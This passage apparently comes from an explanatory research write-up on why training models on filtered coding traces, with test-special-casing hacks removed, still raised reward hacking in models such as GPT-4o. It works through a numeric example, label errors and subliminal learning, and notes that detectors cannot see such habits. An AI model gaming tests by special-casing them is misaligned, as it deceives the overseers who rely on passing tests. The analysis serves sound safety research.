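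Mislabeled samples are unlikely to explain the result, because it also appeared in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge had to decide which was the hack. But the researchers observed the effect only in this coding task and its variant, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

### Whether a habit of thought counts

The final programs did not game the tests, but the reasoning before them often discussed the tests. Half of the samples mentioned a test case, 32% included an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In one sample, the model considered writing a special case to get around the wrong test, then wrote the correct function. The researchers found clearly suspicious reasoning in only two of ten random samples, and one other was borderline.

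The experiment involves two habits, special-casing and thinking about how to pass the tests. Thinking about how to pass the tests counts as a habit even when the final program is correct. The training data contains no special-casing, but it often contains this kind of thinking, which can lead to special-casing.

An invented example shows how hacking can then increase. Suppose that with a neutral prompt, the model thinks about passing the tests in 10% of traces and hacks in 30% of those, for a hacking rate of 3%. With the encouraging prompt, it thinks about the tests in 60% of traces and hacks in 45% of those, for a rate of 27%. Removing the hacks leaves 73 of every 100 traces, and 33 of those 73 (45%) contain the thought. If a model trained on them has the thought that often with a neutral prompt, and still hacks in 30% of those cases, its hacking rate is 14%, compared with 3% before.

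Training on honest endings should make the thought less likely to lead to a hack, but in this example hacking still increases unless that chance falls from 30% to below about 7%. For a model that already thinks about the tests constantly and usually hacks, the same data would reduce hacking. This would explain why GPT-4.1 improved and GPT-4o got worse.

In this example, the filter removed traces with the thought more often than others, because only those led to hacks, and reduced the thought's share from 60% to 45%. The increase came from the change of prompt. If the model had written its traces with the neutral prompt, removing hacks would have reduced the thought's share from 10% to about 7%. A habit can therefore spread for reasons other than the filter's errors, as with amplification under random rewards. The relevant comparison is a model trained on unfiltered traces with the same change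 of prompt.

The labels covered only the final program, so one could object that they were not perfect. If success also required honest reasoning, some of the 146 samples would be false positives, and those errors would be correlated with thinking about the tests. A developer could reasonably adopt that standard, but would have to choose it before training, because anyone could explain away any counterexample by changing the definition of success after seeing the result.

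Researchers could test this explanation directly by training on the programs without the reasoning, or with the reasoning rewritten so that it never mentions the tests. If hacking still increased, planning around the tests could not be the whole cause. The published experiment did not include either version.

Another possible route is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when nothing in them visibly expresses it. This happens mostly when the two models share the same base. In this experiment, the samples led to more hacking than standard training in every model tested, so the effect was probably not purely subliminal. But it was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the samples, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

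If a habit spreads this way, a detector cannot find signs of it in the traces. Neither removing every trace that shows the habit nor using a perfect verifier would reliably stop it. Having an unrelated model write the traces might help, but that model could pass on hidden traits of its own.
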